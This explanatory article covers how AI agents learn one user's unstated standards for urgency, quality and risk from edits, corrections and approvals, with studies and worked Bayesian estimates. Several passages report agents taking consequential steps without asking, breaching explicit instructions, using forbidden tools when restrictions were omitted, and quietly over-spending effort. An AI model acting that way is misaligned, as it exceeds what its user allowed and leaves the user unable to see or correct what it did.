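# How AI agents learn one person's unstated standards for urgency, quality and risk over repeated tasks

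## What an assigner leaves unsaid, and what can be learned about it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, edit documents, run code or send messages, and it works through many steps before returning a result. People who give an agent a task usually describe the task but not their standards for it, such as how soon they need it, how good it must be and what risks are acceptable. A human assistant learns these standards over months. Research on whether an agent can do the same is new, with most studies dating from 2025 and 2026. Most of them measure something related instead, such as preferences about tone or about how often the agent should ask questions, and use language models to simulate users.

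Suppose Ines runs finance and operations at a company of eighty people. Over six weeks she gives the same agent four board papers, a dozen internal notes and five small releases of the software that staff use to claim expenses. Her requests are a line or two long, such as "write up the warehouse lease for the board", "tell the team about the new travel rules" or "ship the fix to the export button". She is the assigner, the person who gives the agent a task and judges the result. She has roughly the following in mind but does not write it down.

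| Kind of task | How soon | How good | How much risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper | Three working days before the meeting | Every figure matches the accounts | Almost none; she would cut a striking claim sooner than risk a wrong one |
| Internal note | Within the hour | Right on the facts; a typo is fine | Some; she will send an incomplete note to get it out today |
| Small release | By the end of the week | Tests pass and she can undo the change | A minor bug is acceptable, except where the change touches payments |

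Each cell holds a soft requirement, which is a standard that the assigner expects the agent to meet but seldom states. It is soft because she would trade it off against others. The "how soon" column lists her urgency norms, meaning how soon she usually expects a given kind of task back. Her quality bar is the lowest quality she will accept for that kind of task, and her risk appetite is how much chance of a bad outcome she accepts for a given gain. For example, Ines would rather get a board paper a day late than get one with a wrong figure, but she would take a vague note now over a precise one tomorrow. An agent that knew every cell would therefore still need to know which standard to relax when it cannot meet them all.

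An agent might learn other things about Ines that are easy to confuse with her soft requirements. If she writes that the lease paper must fit on two pages, that is a stated instruction and the agent has nothing to infer. The board meets on the second Thursday whatever she wants, so that is a fact, although it implies a deadline. Her liking for bar charts is a taste in content. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, separates topical preferences (interests, likes and dislikes) from behavioural ones (tone, reasoning style, habits of interaction), and explicit preferences from those an agent has to infer. Soft requirements belong mostly with the inferred preferences. They fit the division between topical and behavioural preferences badly, since a deadline is neither an interest nor a way of interacting.

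The most closely related concept is interaction preferences, which *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines as how the agent communicates, how much it explains, when it acts alone or contacts the user, and how it asks for missing information. Ines's wish to approve any change to payments is an interaction preference, and she has it because of her risk appetite. The wish is therefore some evidence of that appetite, but an agent could learn to ask before payment changes and still have no idea how large a risk she would take elsewhere.

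### What short requests cost

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, argue that users' requests are so short and high-level that they unavoidably leave the agent discretion over how to do the task. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and used a language-model classifier to find 4,367 in which an agent did not behave as its user expected, excluding posts about agents that simply could not do the task. Those posts contained 6,623 separate incidents, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds. A few correspond closely to Ines's table: spending far more time or money than the task warranted (9.1% of incidents), stopping before the work was complete (4.5%), and taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%).

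But 13.0% of the incidents were breaches of explicit instructions, so they had nothing to do with things left unsaid. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often incidents happen, because people choose what to complain about on Reddit. In a follow-up with 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure they rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. This finding matters more for learning, because an assigner cannot correct a failure she does not notice.

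A missing goal tends to stop an agent from finishing a task, but a missing restriction on how to reach the goal hardly affects completion. In a controlled experiment, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from the instructions for 48 computer tasks and ran five models on them in four harnesses (a harness is the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tools). With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and respected its restrictions in 98.7%. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, agents still finished 77.5% of the time, but compliance fell to 4.7%. When the instructions omitted the goal, completion dropped to 13.8%.

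The fall was that large partly because the researchers had placed forbidden tools and data within the agents' reach. A prohibition on opening a file is also a hard requirement, which nobody means to trade off against speed. Still, Ines is in a similar position when her lease paper comes back looking finished, because she can't tell from that whether the agent checked the figures against the accounts.

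Some users write their standards down. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a study of what people ask of coding agents, groups the requests under four headings: adhering to standards, ensuring quality, solving problems effectively and collaborating with the user. It also describes a recurring demand for small changes that the user can easily reverse, as a way to limit risk. None of the headings is about speed, so urgency may be the standard that people are least likely to write down, though four headings are weak evidence for that.

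### Urgency between people

People misjudge each other's urgency too. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,004 participants in total. In the first, 739 working adults in Spain were randomly assigned to recall non-urgent emails they had either received from colleagues or sent to them outside working hours. Receivers rated how much the colleague expected, wanted and needed an immediate reply, and senders rated how much they themselves did. On a scale from 1 to 7, receivers averaged 3.64 and senders 2.63. Across all the studies, the estimated gap was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54).

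Their last experiment tested a remedy: ending the email with a line in which the sender said the question was not urgent. The 852 participants, all full-time workers in the United States, imagined sending or receiving a work question. All of them read that the question was not urgent, but only half had the line in the email. Among those who imagined an evening email, receivers averaged 3.82 and senders 2.89 without the line. With it, the averages were 2.97 and 2.82, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Receivers already knew the question was not urgent, so the line apparently helped because it came from the sender.

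It is debatable how much of this applies to an agent. The participants recalled or imagined their emails, and Giurge and Bohns compared groups, so they never compared a receiver's guess with the expectation of the person who sent that email. Some studies found the gap during working hours and others did not. Giurge and Bohns also did not test differences in power, and Ines has a good deal of power over her agent. They explain the gap by receivers' worry that replying slowly will make them seem uncommitted. That worry has no obvious counterpart in software, so an agent could just as well err towards slowness. It does seem to hold for agents that a request can leave its reader unsure how soon the sender wants an answer, and that one sentence from the sender can fix this. Erring towards haste also does harm, because an agent that treats the lease paper as due within the hour has less time to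 check the figures, which Ines cares about most.

### A requirement has a person, a kind of task and a date

Suppose Ines sends the first board paper back twice, and the agent records that she is demanding. It then spends an hour polishing a travel note that she wanted in ten minutes. The agent has treated her standard for board papers as if it applied to everything she assigns.

Li and colleagues index each preference, p, by user, context, attribute and time, so the same user can have different settings of the same attribute at work and at home, or in March and in May. Xu and colleagues use a single term for everything an agent believes about a user's preferences, and they describe behavioural preferences as often stable across tasks. An agent built with a single description can use every observation of Ines in every later task, whereas one built with indexed preferences learns her standards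 for board papers only from board papers, and after six weeks it has four cases to learn from.

The evidence favours the index, but not firmly. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, 18 of 56 user–attribute pairs take different settings at work and in private life. The four users are language models playing renamed characters from two television comedies, and the researchers chose settings themselves where the scripts offered no evidence, so this figure is not an estimate for real people. A side result is more informative. When a language model tried to predict a character's settings from an anonymised profile, which kept the personality and manner of speaking, it got 46.4% right, against 45.2% for chance. The profile was almost no help in predicting how the character wanted to be helped, and a description as short as "she is demanding" is unlikely to be a better guide.

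Real respondents also distinguish between kinds of task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) draws on 2,156 written answers about the role people want AI to play in everyday and work tasks. In 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of those about translation, the AI would do the task by itself. For emotional distress, one participant wanted a sounding board. Many respondents would hand over most of a task but keep final approval. One wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Because the percentages pool many people, they show that preferences differ between kinds of task, but not how much any one person's preferences vary.

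The date matters because a bad outcome can change what someone will accept. If a release breaks the expenses tool on payday, Ines may want to approve every release from then on, and what the agent had learned about her tolerance for minor bugs would be out of date. Li and colleagues include five such events per user in their four-month simulation, each resulting from something the agent did.

### Where the learning can be kept

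A language model does not accumulate any of this by itself. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and on its context window, the text it has as input at that moment. Ordinary use does not change the weights, and although the context window fills up during a session, the next session starts with an empty one. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, describes language models as "natively stateless" for this reason. Anthropic likewise explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that each session begins with a fresh context window. If Ines corrects a board paper on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday, the model has no trace of the correction unless another part of the system has kept it.

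An agent can keep what it learned from earlier sessions in a memory store, which is a record outside the model's weights. Retrieval selects items from that record and places them in the model's input for the current task. Claude Code has a simple version of this, with instruction files that the user writes and notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation. Anthropic warns that the model treats them as context and that nothing enforces them, so the model may have a note about Ines's quality standards in its input and still not follow it.

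The alternative is to change the weights by training the model further on one person's history, so the agent doesn't have to look anything up. However, *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory in weights as harder to inspect and edit than an external store, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that deletion is difficult and each update requires another round of training, which is why most deployed agents use stores that people can read.

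In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small set of additional weights on the sessions of each of eight users in a benchmark of long dialogue histories. They compared the result with a system that retrieved five items from a text store. On questions about recent sessions, the trained weights got 59.9% of answers right and retrieval got 47.8%. Eighty sessions later, on the same questions, the trained weights had fallen to 32.4% and retrieval to 40.1%. The training method mattered a great deal, since conventional fine-tuning on the same data got only 36.9% right on recent sessions. When asked about something the user had never mentioned, the trained model sometimes made up an answer, such as a specific salary or body weight, whereas a retrieval system could find nothing relevant and report that.

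The case for a memory store looks strong for someone like Ines. Her agent must be able to find out that she has never indicated how much risk she accepts in a release, and weights handle that kind of question badly. By Fang and colleagues' counts, training also uses fewer tokens than retrieval only after about 100,000 queries to the same memory, and Ines has assigned 21 tasks. One of their results favors training, however. As the trained model's recall of facts decayed, its learned habit of declining unanswerable questions held steady, at 81.7% correct at first and 88.1% after a hundred sessions. A quality bar is arguably more like a habit than a fact. But their questions tested facts about users, so it is still unknown whether weights would hold a working standard that well.

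### The learning cycle

An agent with a memory store can learn in a cycle. When Ines cuts an internal note to half its length before sending it, the agent forms an estimate from the edit, perhaps that she prefers short notes to complete ones. It stores the estimate together with the kind of task it concerns. When she asks for the next note, the agent retrieves the entry and writes something shorter. She may send the note unchanged or add back a paragraph, and the agent can use either reaction to revise its estimate.

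Working systems already roughly follow this pattern. *TellOnce* (2026) turns users' corrections into rules that apply only in certain situations, without changing the model's weights. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared agents with and without memory over 20 sessions, and found that those with memory needed progressively fewer turns than the others to reach an answer that satisfied the user. According to Li and colleagues, an agent may fail to learn a preference from the user's reactions, fail to select the right setting when a decision comes up, or select it but not act on it. The evidence is also one-sided from the start, because the agent sees Ines react only to what it did. If it returns every note within ten minutes, she has no reason to show that an hour would have been fine.

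## What corrections, edits and approvals reveal

The agent infers Ines's standards from how she responds to its work. Some responses are corrections, meaning messages, edits or rejections that show a result should have been different. Others are approvals, reminders or silence. Almost every response has several plausible explanations, and often only one of them concerns her standards.

| What Ines does | Standard it bears on | What else could explain it |
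|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction: "no estimates in board papers, please" | Whichever standard she names, here the quality bar | An objection to this paper only; a board member's request |
| Edit: she deletes a forecast from the lease paper | Quality bar, or risk appetite if the forecast might prove wrong | Taste in wording; news that the agent didn't have |
| Rejection: she sends a release back without comment | Quality bar or risk appetite | Her plans changed; the agent did the wrong task |
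| Approval: she forwards an internal note unchanged | All three, but only as a limit | She had no time to read it |
| Repeated request: she asks for the travel note again in other words | Quality bar | Her first request was unclear; she missed the reply |
| Follow-up: "where is the lease paper?" | Urgency norm | The meeting moved; somebody asked her |
| Silence | All three, very weakly | She hasn't opened it; she fixed it herself; she gave up on it |

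A follow-up is the most direct evidence of urgency, but it comes too late to help with that task. If Ines asks for a note two hours after assigning it, she probably expected it sooner, though she may only be planning her afternoon. A rejection without a reason is harder to use. If Ines rejects a release this way, the agent can't tell whether it was too buggy or too risky.

Even explicit messages differ in how much an agent can learn from them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled praise and four kinds of complaint in users' messages from 109 chatbot conversations. The complaints were rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. An agent learns what would have been acceptable only when the user explains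 the fix. From "This is wrong", it learns that the work fell below Ines's standard, but not what that standard is.

### Approval shows only that the work was good enough

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and Ines's bar for internal notes is 5. The agent always delivers a 9 and she always approves. Each approval shows only that her bar is no higher than 9, so the agent learns almost nothing new from the tenth. Its record would be the same if her bar were 9. The agent won't discover that a 6 would do unless it delivers less, it asks her, or she complains about the excess.

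Work delivered early has the same effect, since a note that Ines accepts after ten minutes shows only that she is willing to wait at least ten minutes. An agent that asks permission before every release and always gets it learns that Ines accepts the small risk that remains after she has checked, but not whether she wanted to be asked. The agent can use these limits to estimate her standards numerically, but the estimate needs some failures as well as successes to be at all precise.

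People do sometimes object to excess, as in some of the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected. Ines would notice a four-page travel note or a fifth request for permission in one morning, but probably not an hour of fact-checking behind a two-line note. The agent is therefore least likely to learn that it does too much when she can't see the extra work.

Approval is also weaker evidence than it appears that the work met the person's standard. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their own opinion. Edits in the first experiment were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers dropped their planned measure of edit size and analysed only whether a writer had made any edit. The paragraphs may already have been accurate, or the writers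 may have settled for something close. Ines may also approve work that is only close to her standard when she has a meeting in five minutes.

Praise can also mislead an agent. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that users often praised a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Few of Ines's requests are like that, but she might well thank the agent for a quick release that skipped the tests.

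### CIPHER: from an edit to a written preference

An edit contains more information than an approval, because the assigner produces an example of what she wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced the method on which later work on edits builds. They assume that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits to a draft, and that a language model can describe this preference in words. Their algorithm, CIPHER, repeats five steps for each task:

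1. It converts the context of the new task into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the k earlier tasks with the most similar vectors.
2. It merges the preference descriptions stored with those tasks into one and writes a draft with that description in the prompt.
3. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone. CIPHER computes the edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited text.
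4. If the distance is above a set tolerance, the model compares the two texts and writes the preference that best explains the changes. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft.
5. It stores the description with the vector of the context.

The goal is to minimise the total edit distance across all tasks. When Ines deletes the forecast from the lease paper, CIPHER might record "avoids speculative claims" and retrieve that preference for the next paper about property, but not for the travel note.

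Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 simulated the user, who had a different hidden preference for each source of documents. The agent had to infer these preferences without being told the source. CIPHER had a lower total edit distance than the methods they compared it with, and the preferences it inferred were significantly similar to the hidden ones. But the hidden preferences were all about style and format, such as bullet points or a formal closing. The simulated user was also unusually diligent. When asked only to edit a draft, GPT-4 changed even satisfactory ones, so the researchers added a step in which it first checked whether any edit was needed.

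Edit distance is a poor measure of how serious a fault is by Ines's standards. Correcting one digit of the rent changes a token or two, while reordering a paragraph for style may change fifty. If CIPHER's tolerance is larger than a couple of tokens, it will treat her correction to the rent as if she had changed nothing.

The rule for small edits also carries over the one-sidedness of approval. Gao and colleagues had a good reason for the rule, because a model asked to explain an edit nobody made would conclude that the user has no preference. But if the agent has stored a description of Ines as wanting every figure in an internal note checked twice, each note she forwards unchanged adds another copy of that description to the memory store.

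An agent can also use edits without writing an explanation of them. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) includes a method that puts the last five pairs of original and edited summaries directly into the prompt. This avoids explaining an edit wrongly, but it leaves Ines with no explanation to read and correct.

### Three uses of the same edit

The same edit can serve as three different kinds of training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of when each kind works. In its setup, the agent first trains on a log whose entries each contain a context, the agent's draft and the user's edited version. The agent then handles a series of new tasks and is penalized on each by the edit distance between its draft and the user's version. Unlike CIPHER, this method changes the model's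 weights, but both require deciding what an edit is evidence of.

The agent can be trained to reproduce Ines's edited lease paper as a model answer, or to prefer it to the original draft, which requires only that her version is an improvement. The agent can also learn from the edit distance to predict how much editing a draft would need, and write drafts that it predicts will need little.

The best way to learn from edits depends on the user and the log. Misra and colleagues assume that every edit has a probability of at least γ of turning the draft into the best possible response. They also assume that users tend to edit towards better responses, and that the strength of this tendency depends on how much likelier the ideal agent would be to write one version than the other. They prove that editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the gap between the agent's behaviour and the ideal. If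 γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the gap can remain, and an agent trained to imitate the edited texts may keep that remaining gap however long the log is.

Training on pairs avoids this problem, but the log has to cover enough kinds of response to rank what the trained agent might write. Learning to predict how much the person will edit a response is the most efficient choice when the other two conditions fail, provided that the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and the log already includes responses close to the ideal.

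They tested parts of the theory on the summaries and emails from Gao and colleagues' study, again with simulated users. A thorough editor fixed everything that conflicted with its hidden preferences, and a partial editor fixed only a random subset of those conflicts each time. Each agent trained on logs from one of the two editors, and all were then tested with the thorough editor. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

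| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as model answer | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edited text as better half of a pair | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained versions | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

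Training on model answers improved summaries a lot when the editor was thorough but hardly at all when it was partial, as the theory predicts. Training on pairs was best for emails, but with the thorough editor it made summaries worse than no training. The last method tries the trained versions on live tasks and increasingly uses those that need little editing. It trailed the best method by at most 0.16 in any column, about the same as combining both uses in one run. The researchers did not test learning from the amount of editing because they found it too hard to implement. Some of the differences are uncertain because each figure averages only three runs.

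Ines probably fixes what bothers her most before the meeting and leaves the rest. Her agent should therefore treat an edited paper as better than the draft, but not assume that it meets her quality bar. The agent also could not copy the training method, because the logs contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails and Ines has assigned only 21 tasks.

More data wouldn't solve over-delivery either. The theory measures an agent's success by how little the user edits and has no term for the time or money the agent spends. An agent that takes three hours to write a travel note gets a perfect score if the user doesn't edit it.

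### Edits to the plan and edits to the wording

Urgency and risk are easier to see in what an agent plans to do than in how it phrases things. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people organise seminars by email. The agent proposes a plan for the day, then a list of actions, then the emails, and the user can change any of them. A language model summarises changes to plans and actions using one prompt, and changes to the format and style of emails using another. The system uses the first set of summaries for later planning and the second for later drafts, so changing "Best regards" to "Thanks" doesn't affect when it follows up with a speaker.

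This separation is useful because some organisers follow up after two days and others wait a week. Deleting "follow up with Prof. Smith today" from a plan is therefore evidence of how soon that organiser wants to follow up. The email filter also discards some evidence. If an organiser deletes a promise to pay for a flight, the deletion may reveal how much risk she accepts, but the prompt treats it as content and records nothing.

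Both prompts include the instruction "Do not infer motives". *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a personal agent needs to infer them, because a record of what someone did gives little guidance about what would help them next. The paper also shows that this is hard, because the same behavior can have different motives. Someone who juggles administrative tasks may be overcommitted, if she also keeps volunteering for more, or may be procrastinating, if her important work lies unfinished. In the paper's evaluation, inferred motives scored higher for depth than the output of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), although the paper says accuracy was not sacrificed.

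It is safer for the agent to store Ines's edit first and record her motive separately, as a guess. If the agent later learns that the landlord had withdrawn the offer, it may have to revise "she avoids speculative claims", but "she deleted the forecast" will still be true. The agent will still need a guess about the motive to decide where the correction applies.

Long and colleagues tested the whole system with ten people, who each scheduled simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Participants' ratings of how well the system matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7, and their ratings of the effort required fell from 3.20 to 1.88, a change just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Their comfort with letting the agent send emails without confirmation rose from roughly 3 to 4.3, but barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something.

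The participants were real assigners, which is unusual in this literature. But the study can't show how much the agent learned from edits alone. Everyone used the full system on both days, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and participants could also write rules for the agent directly. Two organisers later used the system for three real events, with every action requiring their approval. One of them adjusted both its tone and how often it followed up.

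### How noisy is feedback?

An agent first has to recognise that a message is a correction. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, label the feedback in whole conversations. It found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Current models may do better, but the task is difficult because people seldom say that they are giving feedback.

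The feedback was also hard to use. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write new answers for conversations in which users had complained, showing it either the original request alone or the complaint as well. They then trained two smaller models on the results. Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered them in all four on a benchmark of longer, more complex ones. One explanation they suggest is that the longer requests were already clear, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes when it should follow the instructions closely. An agent that has learned a lot about Ines's unstated standards could make the same mistake when she states them in a request.

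Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the way researchers evaluate feedback hides its value. They had a larger and a smaller model revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of revisions that resolved it from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. But when only the revision made with the complaint resolved it, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Liu and colleagues also relied on a language model for their benchmark scores, so they may have missed some of the benefit of feedback.

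The numbers from real conversations are uncertain, however, because human labels agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had resolved the complaint (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better on answers with planted errors (0.81), and complaints helped there too.

More importantly for Ines, Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded feedback that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. They used a model to classify the feedback, and only 47.9% passed this test. For example, they would exclude the remark of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That remark is noise when training a model for everyone, but an agent that plans the same person's meals every week needs it. Both studies pooled feedback from many users, so some of the noise they describe is disagreement between people.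 Neither measured how consistently one person corrects the same kind of work over time, and that consistency limits what an agent can learn from Ines alone.

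## Estimating a person's quality bar and urgency norms from few cases

An agent that has seen only a few of Ines's reactions can still estimate her standards if it adjusts its estimate only part of the way towards each new piece of evidence and tracks how uncertain it is. The statistical methods are old and fairly simple. The numbers for Ines are invented to show the arithmetic.

### The bar as a threshold

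Suppose the agent scores each piece of work from 0 to 100. Ines won't accept everything above some score and reject everything below it, because she reads more closely on some days than on others. The usual way to describe a yes-or-no reaction like this is a logistic curve, which gives the probability that she accepts a piece of work:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(q − b)))

Here q is the quality of the work, b is her quality bar, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When q equals b, she is as likely to accept the work as to reject it. The constant k sets how steeply the probability of acceptance rises around the bar. If b is 60 and k is 0.09, she accepts 29% of work that scores 50, 71% of work that scores 70 and 86% of work that scores 80. If k is 1, she accepts almost nothing below 55 and almost everything above 65. If k is close to zero, her reactions depend little on quality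 and the agent can't learn a bar from them.

Lateness works the same way. Let d be the time in which Ines expects a kind of task back, and t the time the agent takes. Ten extra minutes matter for a travel note but not for a board paper, so the curve should depend on the ratio of the two times, which means using logarithms:

P(soon enough) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(ln d − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/d)^k)

The subtraction is reversed because more time is worse, whereas more quality is better. This k is on a different scale from the first. With d at 60 minutes and k at 3, Ines is satisfied with 89% of notes that take half an hour and 11% of those that take two hours.

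The agent can measure t with a clock, but q is only its own opinion of its work. A constant error in that opinion does little harm, because an agent that scores everything ten points too high will also put Ines's bar ten points too high, and the work it aims for will be about right. Errors that vary from one piece to the next are worse, because they look like inconsistency on her part. A single score also hides the fact that Ines tolerates no mistakes in the figures of a board paper but tolerates some in the wording. The agent could keep a separate bar for each, but then it would have fewer cases for each bar.

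### One correction, then four

Updating b with the logistic curve takes numerical computation, so a simpler model is easier to follow. Before Ines reacts to anything, the agent's belief about her bar for board papers is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 60, with a standard deviation of 15. Under this starting belief, called the prior, there is about a two-in-three chance that her bar is between 45 and 75. The agent then treats each correction as a reading of b that is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. For example, if Ines rewrites the summary of the lease paper and the agent scores her version at 80, that is one reading of 80.

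Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, here amounts to a weighted average. The prior and the reading each count in proportion to one divided by their variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

new estimate = (60/225 + 80/400) / (1/225 + 1/400) = 67.2

The agent has moved 36% of the way from 60 to 80, because 225/(225 + 400) is 0.36. The new variance is 1/(1/225 + 1/400), or 144, so the standard deviation has fallen from 15 to 12. Suppose that Ines makes three more corrections and the four readings average 80. The average of four independent readings has a variance of 400/4 = 100, so the agent moves 225/(225 + 100), or 69%, of the way from 60 to 80. Its estimate is 73.8, with a standard deviation of 8.3.

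Ines's consistency matters as much as the number of corrections. If the noise in her corrections had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, one correction would give the agent as much information as four do now. (A k of 0.09 in the logistic curve corresponds to noise of about 20, so the two models describe an equally consistent person.) The corrections must also be independent. If she makes four comments on one paper on a bad morning, the same mood affects them all, and the agent should count them as little more than one.

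A more serious problem is that the normal model cannot use approvals. Ines corrects work only when it falls below what she wants that day, so an agent that learns from corrections alone sees too many of her demanding days and overestimates her bar. The logistic curve can use approvals too. If the estimate again starts at 60 with a standard deviation of 15, and k is 0.09, approving work that scores 60 lowers the estimate by about 7.5 points. Approving work that scores 90 lowers it by only about 2, because approval of very good work is weak evidence, while rejecting the same work raises it by 15. Both models assume that b stays the same, so the agent needs an extended version if Ines's standards change.

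With four cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting guess of 60. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) shows how to choose a prior from aggregate data, although it estimates a product's quality and not one person's bar. In its example, 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. The operator assumes that about half of the answers are good, so their first guess is that 10% of good answers get a thumbs-up and that users are twice as ready to complain as to praise. The supplier of Ines's agent could similarly start from the average bar of other finance managers who use it.

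### Partial pooling

With so few cases, the agent should use what it learns from one kind of task to estimate Ines's bar for the others, without assuming that she wants the same from all of them. It can do this by splitting the prior variance of 225 into two parts. Suppose 125 is variation between people, because some assigners are more demanding than others about everything, and 100 is variation between kinds of task for the same person. Her bar for board papers is then 60, plus an amount that applies to all her tasks, plus an amount that applies only to board papers.

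A reading of 80 from a board paper is 20 points above the prior, and the total variance of a reading is 125 + 100 + 400 = 625. The agent attributes 125/625 of the 20 points, or 4.0, to Ines's general standards. It attributes 100/625, or 3.2 points, to her standards for board papers in particular, and the remaining 12.8 to noise. Her estimated bar therefore rises by 7.2 points for board papers, as before, and by 4.0 for internal notes, to 64.

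Statisticians call this partial pooling. With complete pooling, the agent would attribute all of the variance of 225 to differences between people and raise both estimates by 7.2. An agent does roughly this when it sees two rejected board papers and records that Ines is demanding. With no pooling, the agent would attribute all of the variance to the kind of task and leave the estimate for notes at 60.

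Partial pooling also limits how far one kind of task can change the estimate for another. Even after hundreds of board-paper readings averaging 80, the estimate for notes would rise no higher than 71.1, and its standard deviation would still be 12.5, because board papers contain no evidence about how her notes differ. Readings from the notes themselves affect that estimate much more. After four board-paper readings averaging 80, the estimate for notes is 67.7. A single note reading of 40 lowers it to 59.2, while the estimate for board papers drops by less than 2 points.

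The agent can't work out the split from Ines's tasks alone. A supplier with thousands of assigners could work it out by comparing how much quality bars vary between people with how much they vary across one person's tasks.

### Choosing a target

For a board paper, the agent should aim above its estimate of 73.8, because Ines's bar is as likely to lie above that estimate as below it, and a wrong figure in front of the board would hurt her more than an hour of unnecessary checking. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which is about evaluating language models from a small number of trials, explains that the mean of the updated belief is the best estimate when the penalty is the square of the error. That penalty treats errors in both directions alike, so it doesn't suit a board paper.

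Suppose each point of shortfall is three times as bad as each point of excess. Raising the target by a point then reduces the loss by 3 if her bar is above the target and increases it by 1 if her bar is below. Let F be the probability that her bar is below the target. The agent should keep raising the target until the expected increase equals the expected reduction, which happens when F = 3(1 − F), or F = 0.75. The best target is therefore the 75th percentile of the agent's belief about her bar, b. In a normal distribution, the 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so after four readings the target is 73.85 + 0.674 × 8.32, or about 79.5.

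| Readings averaging 80 | Estimate of the bar | Standard deviation | Target (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 15.0 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 67.2 | 12.0 | 75.3 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 8.3 | 79.5 |
| 16 | 78.0 | 4.7 | 81.2 |

The margin above the estimate shrinks from 10 points to 3 as the agent collects more readings from her. The target rises only because these readings are above the prior. If four readings had averaged 60 instead, the estimate would have stayed at 60, but the target would have fallen from 70.1 to 65.6, saving the agent work.

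For an internal note, exceeding the bar may instead be worse than falling short, because Ines wants it out within the hour and doesn't mind a typo. If it is three times as bad, the agent should aim at the 25th percentile of its belief about the bar. After four board papers and no notes, its belief about the bar for notes has a mean of 67.7 and a standard deviation of 13.3, which gives a target of 58.7. The estimated bars for notes and board papers differ by only 6 points, but the targets differ by more than 20.

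The agent should aim to be early if being late is worse than being early. Suppose it first guesses that the person expects a note within 60 minutes, give or take a factor of two, and then sees one case that suggests 15 minutes. If it gives that case a weight of 36% on the logarithmic scale, its estimate falls to 36 minutes. If being late is three times as bad as being early, the agent should aim for about 25 minutes.

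These calculations treat quality and time separately, so the agent can't learn from them how many minutes a point of quality is worth to Ines when it can't meet both targets.

### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Google deployed a system with most of these parts sixteen years ago. Priority Inbox, which Aberdeen (2010), in *Email overload?*, announced as a test feature of Gmail, picks out a user's important mail. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, explain that it predicts the probability p that the user will act on a message within a set time, for example by opening or answering it. It describes each message by several hundred features f, such as how much of the sender's mail the user normally reads, and combines them with two sets of weights:

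s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

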